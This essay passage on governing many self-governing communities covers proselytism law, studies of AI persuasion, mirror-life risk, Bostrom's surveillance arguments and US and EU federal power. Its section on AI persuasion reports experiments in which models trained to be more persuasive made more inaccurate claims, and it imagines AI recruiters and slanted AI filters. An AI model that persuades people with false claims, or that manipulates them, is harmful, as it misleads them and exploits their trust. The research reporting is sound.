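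Warning someone about ancestral karma is hard to distinguish from telling Zounara that the devil possessed her children. Nobody can test either claim, and both frighten a parent. The main difference is that the Japanese followers were allegedly after money, which leaves evidence that a judge can examine. Japan's legislators relied on this difference in a December 2022 law that forbids fundraisers to ask donors to borrow or sell their homes to fund a donation. A court can enforce that law without deciding whether karma exists. It can do less for someone who gives up her career and friends but not her property.

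### What experiments on AI persuasion found

Until recently, a recruiter needed people with time to knock on doors. An AI system can hold millions of conversations at once, in almost any language. In December 2025, two groups of researchers published large experiments on how persuasive AI systems are.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, writing in *Science*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 AI models, and measured agreement on a 100-point scale. They found that how developers trained and instructed a model mattered more than its size. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the best instructions added up to 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point on average. The researchers estimated that a model optimised in every way would move people by about 16 points,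 and those who initially disagreed by about 26. When they contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

The most effective approach was to pack the conversation with factual claims. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded people, since a model that has to produce many facts may run out of true ones.

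In a *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential vote. The model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, with about 3,600 people in total, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved by around 10 points. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

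AI can also change beliefs that people hold strongly. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked people who believed in a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

None of this measures conversion. A participant who moves 10 points on a tax question doesn't have to change her friends, diet or home, as a convert may have to. The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied early American members of the Unification Church in the 1960s and concluded that people joined largely because they had formed close bonds with members and had weak ties elsewhere. Eileen Barker, a British sociologist, followed more than 1,000 people who attended the church's workshops around London in 1979. About 90 percent did not join, and many who did soon left. This is good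 evidence against the theory that the church could brainwash anyone who attended.

An AI companion that talked to a lonely person every night for a year might supply the bond that Lofland and Stark described. Short experiments with paid volunteers can't tell us whether it would. Even a very low success rate might matter, though, because the number of recruits is

R = N × a × j,

where *N* is the number of people contacted, *a* is the share who agree to visit and *j* is the share of visitors who join for good. Suppose that one person in 10,000 visits and one visitor in 20 stays. A missionary who speaks to 1,000 people a year would wait 200 years for a recruit, on average. A system that speaks to 10 million people would gain 50 in a single campaign. These rates are invented, but they show why a method that fails almost every time could still worry a small community.

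### Rules for the people who send messages

Requiring an AI to disclose that it is an AI would be the least intrusive rule, but it would probably do little to reduce persuasion. The participants in the *Science* and *Nature* experiments knew they were talking to an AI and changed their views anyway. When Isabel Gallegos and colleagues labelled policy messages as written by an AI, nearly everyone believed the label, but it did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

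Requiring recruiters to disclose whom they represent may be more useful. Kyriakaki told the appeal court that she would not have let her visitors in if they had said they were Jehovah's Witnesses. The Japanese ministry's case also began with recruiters who hid their church affiliation. In 1988 the California Supreme Court allowed two former members to sue the Unification Church for fraud over such concealment, without examining whether its teachings were true. A rule that all recruiters must name their community at the start would cover both people and machines, and the central authority could test compliance by posing as a potential recruit.

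A ban on deception could go further, but only for claims that can be checked. A community that promises wages it doesn't pay, or says that members can leave when they can't, is lying about facts. Nobody can check a promise of heaven. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the US Supreme Court ruled that a jury could not decide whether a religious group's claims of miraculous healing were true, which left only the question of whether its leaders sincerely believed them. An AI recruiter may have no beliefs, so a court would have to ask whether the people who run it believe its claims.

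Limits on targeting sound attractive because personal data seems to give skilled persuaders dangerous power. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) warns of "precision propaganda" aimed at each person's psychological weaknesses. The *Science* results give little support to that fear so far, since personalised arguments worked only slightly better than general ones. But the experiments did not test the effect of choosing whom to approach. A recruiter who uses data to find people who have just lost a spouse or a job may gain far more from it than one who uses it to adjust arguments. Such recruitment is close to the pressure on people in distress that the Strasbourg court called improper. A rule against it would require the authority to inspect recruiters' data, and it would also apply to chaplains who visit the bereaved unless it exempted them.

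### A community's filter and a member's access

Ramsahoye describes two ways a world of many communities could fail. If borders are too open, one culture may spread until it replaces all the others, and if they are too closed, communities may become traps whose members cannot leave or even learn about alternatives. Ramsahoye expects AI to make both outcomes more likely, because it could write the propaganda and also screen every incoming message. The essay is speculative and offers no experiments, but Ramsahoye is right that letting communities defend themselves creates a problem, because a filter good enough to stop a hostile campaign can also stop a letter from a daughter who left.

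An AI filter could slant content as well as block it. For example, it could summarise a foreign newspaper so that every other community sounded miserable, and readers might never notice. The community's leaders would then be using the filter to persuade a captive audience, without the disclosure that outsiders owe.

An individual right to unfiltered access would prevent this, but it would also remove limits that many members want. Alexander's dieters moved to an island without open boxes of donuts because they did not trust themselves to resist them. Some religious parents want a town without smartphones for the same reason, and each household that gives in makes it harder for the rest to hold out.

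A compromise would let the community filter by default and let any adult turn the filter off. This would work only if neighbours could not tell who had done so. Many ultra-Orthodox Israelis use "kosher" phones, which are approved by rabbis and cannot open the internet. The phones have recognisable numbers, so a school can tell which parents have switched to another kind. When Israel's communications minister moved in 2022 to let people keep their numbers after switching, leading rabbis fought the change because they understood that a secret choice would be much harder to discourage.

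The central authority would therefore have to guarantee a private connection and the anonymity of anyone who used it. That requires more than Alexander's ban but less than sending a teacher to every home, and it imposes no message on people who prefer the filter. I think it is the best of these options for adults. It does not help children, whose parents would control the device.

### Judging undue influence without judging doctrine

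English courts have long offered some protection to people who give their property to a community they have joined. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman who had given nearly all her property to an Anglican sisterhood asked for it back after leaving. The sisterhood's rules required members to obey the superior and forbade them to seek outside advice without her permission. The judges held that when someone with such power over a person receives so large a gift, the law presumes undue influence unless the giver had independent advice. They did not find that anyone had acted dishonestly or ask whether a vow of poverty was wise. The woman still lost because she had waited about six years to sue.

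This test depends on the relationship, the size of the gift and the lack of advice, all of which an outsider can establish. It also gives a community a reason to let its members talk to strangers, because gifts from people who have had independent advice are harder to challenge. It works less well for gifts of time or obedience, which no court can return. The choice of judges also matters, because judges drawn only from the majority may treat as manipulation in other communities what they accept as ordinary devotion in their own churches, as Valticos arguably did. A panel drawn partly from small and unpopular communities would be less likely to do this.

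Better evidence would also help. Martens complained that the Greek courts had only an extremely vague idea of what Kokkinakis had said to Kyriakaki, but still convicted him of trying to change her beliefs. An AI recruiter can keep a complete transcript, which the authority could require it to store and release only if the person it spoke to complains. Judges could then look for threats, false promises and hidden identities. But the elders of a closed community would have strong reason to try to obtain these transcripts, which would show which members had been asking about life outside.

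## Dangerous technology developed by one community

A community that dislikes its neighbours' missionaries can filter the messages it receives and close its borders, but neither measure would help if a laboratory in a neighbouring community released something that could kill people everywhere. Because nobody could repair the damage from this most extreme kind of spillover, a central authority would have to act before anyone was harmed.

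### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life relies overwhelmingly on one form of each. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, and a few may be useful as medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life, which nobody has created, would be an organism built entirely from the opposite forms.

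In December 2024, 38 scientists, including the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, warned against creating mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems evolved to recognise ordinary microbes, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria, as might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists also published a 300-page technical report in which, according to McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (2024), they claimed that mirror organisms could fatally infect people and drive vulnerable species to extinction.

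The scientists wanted researchers to stop pursuing mirror bacteria and funders to stop paying for such work, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. Their request, quoted by Common Dreams, included organisms "with engineered biocontainment measures". Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. Several American funders have since confirmed they will not support attempts to create it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and the scientists do not believe anyone is now trying.

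Some experts think the warning went too far. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that one critic, Dr. Perrin, thought the scientists had said too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many drugs doctors already have. Supporters of the halt accept that some antibiotics might work, but they doubt that anyone could distribute enough in a pandemic, and drugs would not save wild plants and animals. In Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026), the materials scientist Richard Robinson called a working mirror bacterium "an enormous leap" from present chemistry and said nobody knows how one would behave. Another expert took the threat "not at all" seriously because no one had come close to making one. That is a good reason to think the danger is distant, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if somebody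 succeeded.

By late 2026 several advisory bodies had taken the warning seriously. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, puts the creation of such an organism at least a decade away, but calls for "red lines" and a global forum well before then. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, dates the board's conclusions to March. In November Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, gave a range of ten to 30 years, while *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of up to 50. In October the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research* advised the European Commission that prevention was better than later countermeasures. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an international group, with co-chairs from the United States,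 South Africa, Europe and China, that set out to draft recommendations for governments. A laboratory with its own money could ignore all of this advice.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that people have not yet drawn one to luck.

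Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

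| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, unaware of a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
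| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |

Mirror life could fit more than one of these types. Careful researchers might have released a mirror organism without suspecting the danger, which would have been Type 0, but the public warning has made that less likely. If creating one became cheap, the danger would be closer to Type 1. Persuading responsible scientists to stop may be enough for Type 0, but for Type 1 the authority must also stop people who want the catastrophe.

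Bostrom argues that threats of punishment cannot prevent every attack, because some people do not care what happens to them. Even halving their number might cut the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10 percent, since for many such technologies the remaining half would be more than enough to cause a disaster. States would therefore need preventive policing good enough to catch almost anyone who began preparing an attack. They would also need global governance, because a single state that refused to police its citizens could endanger everybody. A thin framework is supposed to let communities refuse such policing if their constitutions protect privacy, but Bostrom says that a state that refused only for this reason would resemble a failed state that harbours pirates, even if it governed well otherwise.

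### A thousand independent communities

The number of communities matters because small risks accumulate. If *n* communities each have a chance *p* of causing a global catastrophe in any year, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *t* years is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t).

Suppose that each of 1,000 communities has a one in 10,000 chance per year of developing a technology that harms other communities. At that level of risk, each community could reasonably call itself safe.

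| Capable communities | Yearly chance for each | Chance in one year | Chance in fifty years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.9% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 4.9% |

Halving every community's risk barely changes the result over fifty years. Limiting the technology to ten communities changes it far more, but restricts the other 990. Defences that stopped 99 of every 100 incidents from becoming catastrophes (last row) would also change it far more, and they might not restrict any community.

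The assumption of independence matters a great deal, and it fits mirror life badly because the biology that determines whether mirror bacteria could spread in the wild is the same for every laboratory. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the technology is harmless and a 10 percent chance that each of the 1,000 communities runs a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. The average risk per community is still 0.01 percent a year, but the chance of catastrophe over fifty years falls from 99.3 percent to about 10 percent, because the technology is probably harmless everywhere. Ten percent is still terrible, but finding out whether the technology is dangerous would be very valuable. The scientists who asked for the halt also recommended studying the risks in ways that would not bring a mirror organism closer.

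### The most optimistic judgement

A community does not have to be malicious or careless to cause a disaster. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that several groups can each take some action, such as releasing an organism or publishing a discovery, and that one group acting is enough. Each group wants to do good and acts only if it believes the benefits exceed the harm. If the action's true value is *V*, and group *i* misjudges it by an error *e*ᵢ, somebody acts whenever

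max(V + eᵢ) > 0.

The group with the most optimistic estimate therefore decides for everyone. If the action is harmful and each group has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial, a single group will probably refrain. With five groups judging independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent, and with 20 it is 97 percent.

Groups can reduce the unilateralist's curse by comparing their reasons before acting, or by agreeing to follow a majority. If every group had a veto, the most pessimistic one would decide, and could block a valuable vaccine. A majority vote prevents either the most optimistic or the most pessimistic group from deciding alone, but it gives other communities a say over what one community may study.

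So far, discussion among scientists has worked fairly well for mirror life. People who had hoped to create it looked at the risks together and gave up the goal. But they belong to a small field whose members depend on the same funders and journals. The UN board warns that progress could lower the cost of creating mirror life and widen the range of people who might attempt it. A voluntary halt would then be less reliable, because more groups would have to agree to it.

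### A camera around every neck

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far preventive policing might go. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software analyzes the recordings, blurs intimate body parts, and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who may question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

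He does not recommend building it and leaves the overall balance of arguments open. But he argues that waiting for a clear threat may mean acting too late, because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days. One possibility is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that institutions to regulate dangerous AI innovations may have to come early, because AI could speed up the invention of means of global destruction.

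A system that can find one plotter among millions can also find dissidents, and keeping it switched off protects them only as long as the people in charge choose to do so. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help despots survive rebellions or let an intolerant majority impose its views on all of life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival left to show that things could be better. This risk would also accumulate over time. If such an authority had a 1 percent chance each year of falling into the wrong hands, the chance over fifty years would be almost 40 percent, and its new rulers would have an exceptionally effective tool for staying in power.

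False alarms would be another problem. Bostrom mentions locking people up in advance if unreliable signs suggest a greater than 1 percent chance that they will try to destroy a city. He thinks that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter. He may be right about the public, but many of those innocent people would likely belong to unpopular sects with unfamiliar habits and private laboratories.

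In his post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the case for such measures has a factual basis, because he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage through guns, germs, hacking or similar means. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules designed around unlikely extremes may govern ordinary life badly. His objection about data is weaker for mirror life, because past trends are poor evidence about an organism that has never existed, but his worry about bad law still applies to any surveillance that such a danger might be used to justify.

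### Defences, liability and scarce inputs

Less intrusive measures might provide much of the protection needed. Bostrom himself favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as systems that spot disease outbreaks early. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. Detection does not stop an infection, but early warning could give people time to contain one.

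Making communities pay for the damage they cause works for gradual harms. Bostrom notes that polluters can be held accountable after they emit, and that the world can tolerate a few who escape. No community could pay for a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to sue in. The authority could instead require laboratories to have insurance before they open, which would stop any that no insurer would cover. But experience with nuclear power is discouraging. Private insurers would not cover the full risk of a reactor accident, so in 1957 the US Congress capped operators' liability.

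Nuclear weapons are a more encouraging example in another respect, because governments have been able to concentrate on controlling the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used to make them. A weapon requires several kilograms of either material, and both are hard to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. For biology, Bostrom suggests background checks in some laboratories and a small number of closely monitored suppliers for certain services. Such controls would affect a few specialists without intruding on other people's homes.

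Targeted controls work only while the dangerous activity depends on something scarce. They would fail against Bostrom's imaginary household bomb because its ingredients are everywhere. Mirror life is still relatively easy to control because the technical obstacles are large and there are few experts. A central authority could therefore begin with funders and specialist laboratories, and would need a strong reason to go further while those conditions lasted.

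### When people dispute the odds

A framework might adopt a single rule that no community may risk a global catastrophe. How much this rule restricts depends on how much risk it forbids, even though it sounds narrow because it leaves marriage, schooling and diet alone. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If that is enough to justify coercion, a critic could justify stopping almost any new technology just by suggesting such a chance, and its developers may be unable to rule it out by experiment.

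Experts can also be wrong about whether a technology is safe. Physicists have calculated that the chance of a particle accelerator destroying the planet is negligible, but Bostrom points out that calculations can contain hidden flaws. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of about six megatons, with an upper limit of eight. It was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would not contribute. If officials must always allow for such errors, no analysis will be reassuring enough. A religious sect that believes sin will end the world could also invoke the rule, because it would see sin as a global catastrophic risk.

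The standard used to uphold Canada's polygamy ban, a reasoned apprehension of harm, would make the problem worse, because almost any frightening theory with some expert support might meet it. A safer rule would name the technology it bans. Officials could enforce a ban on creating self-replicating mirror organisms without estimating probabilities. Banning another technology could require agreement from a large majority of communities and evidence of physical danger that sceptical scientists had been able to examine. Bostrom's argument fits this approach, since he asks only for the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Creating mirror life may already be such an act. The synthetic biologist John Glass, quoted by Ireland, says that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea.

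People agree much less about the steps that lead to a mirror organism than about creating one. The Ethics Advice Mechanism describes a continuum from mirror molecules in medicines to whole organisms, and wants policymakers to start discussing where research should stop. The scientists who issued the 2024 warning would let work on medicines continue but consider controls on some technologies that could lead to mirror life. A ban on only the final step might come too late, because by then many groups could be able to take it. But each earlier stopping point would forbid safer and more useful work and bring more laboratories under inspection. Even a rule that names a single organism can therefore grow to cover much more, though only within one field of research, where affected scientists could anticipate it.

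### Bodies with narrow mandates

*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* (2026), a post on the blog Unifixion, argues that the more urgent a global problem is, the narrower the mandate of the body that handles it should be. The post is answering a common argument that the world cannot be an archipelago of self-governing societies because it needs a strong central body to control nuclear weapons, carbon emissions or AI research. Its main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The post warns that if activists used the agency to promote feminism in Iran, it would lose its credibility, and the result would be "not a feminist Iran but a nuclear Iran".

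Cooperation is a strong reason to limit what inspectors report. A closed community is more likely to admit an inspector who looks only for a dangerous organism than one who will also report on how it treats women. But the first inspector may have to say nothing about an abused child, or leave the matter to another body with its own rules of evidence.

The post is less convincing about how easily mandates stay narrow. It says the only task of Alexander's UniGov is to protect the right to leave, but UniGov takes on several others during his story. The author also argues that anyone who wants a global treaty should be willing to abolish another central agency, such as the US Social Security Administration, and that those who refuse can't really think the problem is urgent. But a person can want both pensions and protection from pandemics without contradiction.

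The IAEA has kept to nuclear matters, but its powers have grown. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency was checking the sites Iraq had declared. The purpose of the inspections stayed the same, but the old methods had failed, so in 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared work. The agency still cannot force a determined state to comply. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

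An inspection mandate is easier to keep narrow if the inspectors' tools collect little unrelated information. A reliable test for mirror organisms would reveal almost nothing about a community's prayers, politics or family life. Freedom tags would record all of these, and a later government could search the recordings for something else without installing new cameras. If mirror life became easy enough to make in a kitchen, testing a few laboratories would no longer be enough, and the authority would have to choose between entering homes and accepting the risk.

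## Federal power over activities that spill across state lines

Almost everyone would give a central authority power over an organism that could kill people in every community. But most spillovers are far smaller, and nearly everything people do affects someone elsewhere. A framework that lets its central authority act on spillovers must therefore specify which ones count or leave that decision to judges. American judges have been working on this problem for two centuries.

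The US Constitution lists the powers of Congress and leaves the rest to the states. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate trade with foreign nations, with Native American tribes and "among the several States". The Supreme Court came to read this clause more broadly, although its text has never been amended. In 1895 the Court refused to let the federal government use it against a combination that controlled about 98 percent of the country's sugar refining, because it considered refining to be manufacture, not commerce. By 1942 the Court was applying the clause even to wheat that a farmer fed to his own chickens.

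### One farmer's wheat

Roscoe Filburn kept cows and poultry on a small farm in Ohio and grew some winter wheat. He sold part of the crop, fed part to his animals, ground some into flour for his family and kept the rest as seed. Under a 1938 law meant to hold up wheat prices, federal officials allotted him 11.1 acres of wheat for 1941, but he sowed 23. According to the Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the extra 11.9 acres produced 239 bushels. The penalty was 49 cents a bushel, or $117.11 in total, whether or not he sold any of the extra wheat. He would have owed nothing if he had fed it to his animals as hay instead of threshing it.

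Filburn argued that growing and eating wheat at home was local, and that any effect on trade between states was indirect. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for a unanimous court, replied that the question depended on the actual economic effect rather than on labels such as "local" and "indirect". Wheat in a barn can affect the national price in two ways. The farmer may decide to sell it if prices rise, and even if he never sells it, he doesn't buy the wheat he would otherwise have needed.

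Filburn's 239 bushels could not have moved the price of wheat by themselves. American farmers grew more than 900 million bushels that year, nearly four million times as much. Justice Jackson answered that Filburn's contribution, "taken together with that of many others similarly situated, is far from trivial". The amount of wheat farmers used at home varied by more than 20 percent of an average crop, which made it the least predictable part of demand.

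If each of *n* people has an effect *e*, this reasoning lets Congress regulate every one of them whenever

n × e

is substantial, however small *e* is. The economics is sound. If everyone whose own effect is negligible were free to ignore a quota, nobody would have to obey it. Small risks from a thousand laboratories accumulate in the same way. But the formula contains no limit of its own, because *n* depends on whom a judge counts as similarly situated, and most activities matter to the economy if enough people take part. Congress itself had exempted farms with no more than 15 acres of wheat, but nothing in Jackson's reasoning required it to.

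Much of the spillover in this case also came from federal policy. Farmers who kept to their allotments received about $1.16 a bushel when the world price was 40 cents. Home-grown wheat was a problem for Congress largely because it undermined the price Congress was supporting. In the law's defence, Filburn could benefit from the high price too, and 81 percent of the farmers who voted in a referendum had approved the quotas. Jackson left the fairness of the plan to Congress and cited Chief Justice John Marshall's warning that effective restraints on the commerce power would have to come from politics.

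### Two limits in the 1990s

For more than fifty years after the Supreme Court changed course in 1937, it struck down no major federal law for exceeding the commerce power. In March 1992, a 12th-grade student in San Antonio took a concealed handgun and five bullets to school. Texas charged him but dropped the case the next day, when federal agents charged him under a 1990 law that banned guns in school zones.

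In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the government defended a federal ban on guns in school zones by arguing that guns in schools hurt the national economy. It said they lead to violence, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and that frightened pupils learn less and become less productive workers. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for a five-justice majority of the Supreme Court, replied that this argument would also let Congress control marriage, divorce and the school curriculum, since these affect productivity too. He could not think of any activity that the argument would leave beyond Congress's power.

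Rehnquist therefore allowed Congress to add up many small effects only if the activity is economic, or if controlling it is essential to a larger economic scheme. Growing wheat met this test, but carrying a gun near a school did not. He admitted that earlier judges had "taken long steps" towards unlimited federal power, and he did not reverse any of those steps, but he wrote that "we decline here to proceed any further."

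Congress easily got around the ruling. In 1996 it passed the ban again, but required prosecutors to show that the gun had moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce. Prosecutors can usually do so because most guns have crossed a state line at some point.

The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morrison* (2000) was harder for Congress to legislate around. Christy Brzonkala, a student at Virginia Tech, accused two football players of raping her and sued them under a 1994 law that let victims of gender-motivated violence seek damages in federal court. This time Congress had collected extensive evidence that such violence kept women from travelling and working, and raised medical costs. Five justices held that this evidence was not enough to uphold the law, because the same reasoning would let Congress regulate murder and every other violent crime. They did not, however, adopt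 a blanket rule against adding up the effects of noneconomic activity in future cases.

Under these limits, Congress can regulate chicken feed but cannot give a rape victim a right to sue. The court was asking whether a problem was national, not how serious it was. The result seems perverse if the purpose of central power is to prevent serious harm. A thin framework would produce the same result if it gave the central authority power over spillovers but set no separate minimum standard of treatment.

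### Six plants and an insurance mandate

In August 2002, county deputies and federal drug agents visited Diane Monson, a Californian who grew marijuana for severe back pain on her doctor's recommendation. The deputies concluded that state law allowed it. After a three-hour standoff, the federal agents seized and destroyed her six plants.

Monson was not selling anything, and a federal appeals court had treated growing medical marijuana at home under state law as a separate class of activity from drug dealing. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), six Supreme Court justices sided with the federal government. The majority compared her plants to Filburn's wheat, since both could affect a national market, and considered the whole marijuana market instead of separating medical users from other growers. Congress needed only a rational basis for thinking that an exemption would leave a "gaping hole" in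 its ban. Under this approach, the outcome can depend on how broadly a court defines the class of activity.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that states should be able to experiment with medical marijuana policies. They did so anyway, and from 2014 Congress repeatedly barred the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct their laws. Politics restrained federal power, as Marshall had expected.

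The next limit concerned people who chose not to buy something. A 2010 health law required most Americans to have insurance or pay a penalty. The government argued that uninsured people still get sick and that hospitals treat many of them without payment. This care cost about $43 billion in 2008, and Congress estimated that it added more than $1,000 a year to the average family's premiums. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the effect was real but held that the power to regulate commerce does not let Congress force people to take part in it. Otherwise, he wrote, Congress could order everyone to buy vegetables, because bad diets also raise medical costs. Four other justices agreed with him on this point. He then joined the remaining four to uphold the penalty as a tax, which Congress later reduced to zero.

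Federal power grew quickly and then leveled off. Between 1937 and 1942 the Supreme Court gave up most of the limits earlier justices had set. Since 1995 it has refused several extensions of federal power but has returned almost nothing to the states. Congress kept the gun ban by rewording it, and the Court upheld the insurance penalty as a tax. Victims of gender-motivated violence lost their federal right to sue but could still sue under state law.

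The plateau may not last. The rulings that drew new limits were all decided by one vote, and two of the five justices in the 1995 majority, Anthony Kennedy and Antonin Scalia, later sided with the government over Monson's plants. Federal laws also keep creating new interstate effects for Congress to control. Monson's plants threatened to undermine a federal ban, as Filburn's wheat had threatened to undermine a federally supported price. Uninsured patients cost others so much partly because a 1986 federal law requires hospitals to treat emergencies even if the patient can't pay.

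### Tobacco advertising in Europe

The European Union has a similar power. Its treaties let it replace differing national rules with common ones if this helps the internal market, the area in which goods, services and people move freely between member states. A large enough majority of governments can adopt such a law over the others' objections.

In 1998 the EU used this power to ban almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaties did not let it harmonise national laws simply to protect health, so its legislators argued that differing national bans obstructed trade in magazines and distorted competition. Germany, which had voted against the law, challenged it.

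The EU's Court of Justice annulled the ban in October 2000. It held that the internal market power does not allow the EU to regulate the market in general. A law must genuinely aim to remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition, and differences between national rules do not prove that such obstacles exist. The judges accepted that banning advertisements in magazines might help trade, because magazines cross borders. But banning them on posters, hotel ashtrays and café parasols did not help trade. The law also did not guarantee that a magazine without tobacco advertisements could be sold throughout the EU.

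In 2003 the EU adopted a narrower ban covering the press, radio, the internet and sponsorship of cross-border events. Germany sued again and lost in 2006. The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill later complained that the court's rulings had become a "drafting guide" for legislators, much as happened with the American gun ban. The European limit still left poster and cinema advertising to the member states, and Germany continued to allow cigarette billboards until the end of 2021.

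The EU also has a political check. Under the principle of subsidiarity, it should act only when member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Since December 2009, national parliaments have had eight weeks to object to a proposal on this ground. Each country has two votes. If objections reach a third of the votes, or a quarter for proposals on policing and criminal justice, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, must review its proposal. Parliaments triggered this procedure, called a yellow card, three times in its first fifteen years.

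| Proposal | Votes against | Votes needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules on the right to strike (2012) | 19 | 18 | The Commission withdrew it |
| A European public prosecutor (2013) | 18 | 14 | The Commission kept it, and 20 countries went ahead in 2017 |
| Pay for workers posted abroad (2016) | 22 | 19 | The Commission kept it, and it became law in 2018 |

Even in 2012 the Commission denied that it had breached subsidiarity and said it was withdrawing the proposal for lack of political support. National parliaments never reached the higher threshold of half the votes, at which EU governments or the European Parliament can stop a proposal more easily.

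The procedure is weak mainly because the body that wrote the proposal also judges the objections. In 2016 EU leaders offered Britain a stronger version, in which 55 percent of parliamentary votes could block a proposal unless the EU changed it to meet their concerns, but the offer lapsed when Britain voted to leave. A real veto could also let parliaments block rules on problems that do cross borders. Most of the parliaments that opposed the 2016 rules on posted workers were in poorer countries whose workers competed abroad on lower wages, and they had reason to defend that advantage whether or not the problem crossed borders.

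### One rule for AI or fifty

The argument that differing laws obstruct trade is also central to an American dispute over artificial intelligence. In his executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Donald Trump complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". He wrote that the patchwork burdened start-ups, that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers, and that some states were regulating beyond their borders.

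Because a president cannot repeal state laws, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, but not otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

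A developer usually trains one AI model and offers it throughout the country, and training a different one for each state may be impractical. A large state with strict rules could then in effect set them for everyone, as California's critics said it had done with pork. This is a better case for a single rule than the number of state bills. The administration cited more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures as evidence of a patchwork, according to HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, but that count overstates the difficulty because most bills never become law.

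This spillover is real, but both strict and lax states can cause it. Congress has a reason to limit how strict state rules can be when one state's rules burden people elsewhere, and a reason to set a minimum when a lax state lets a developer release a dangerous model that people can use anywhere. A general power over spillovers permits either, so Congress needs some other basis for choosing between them.

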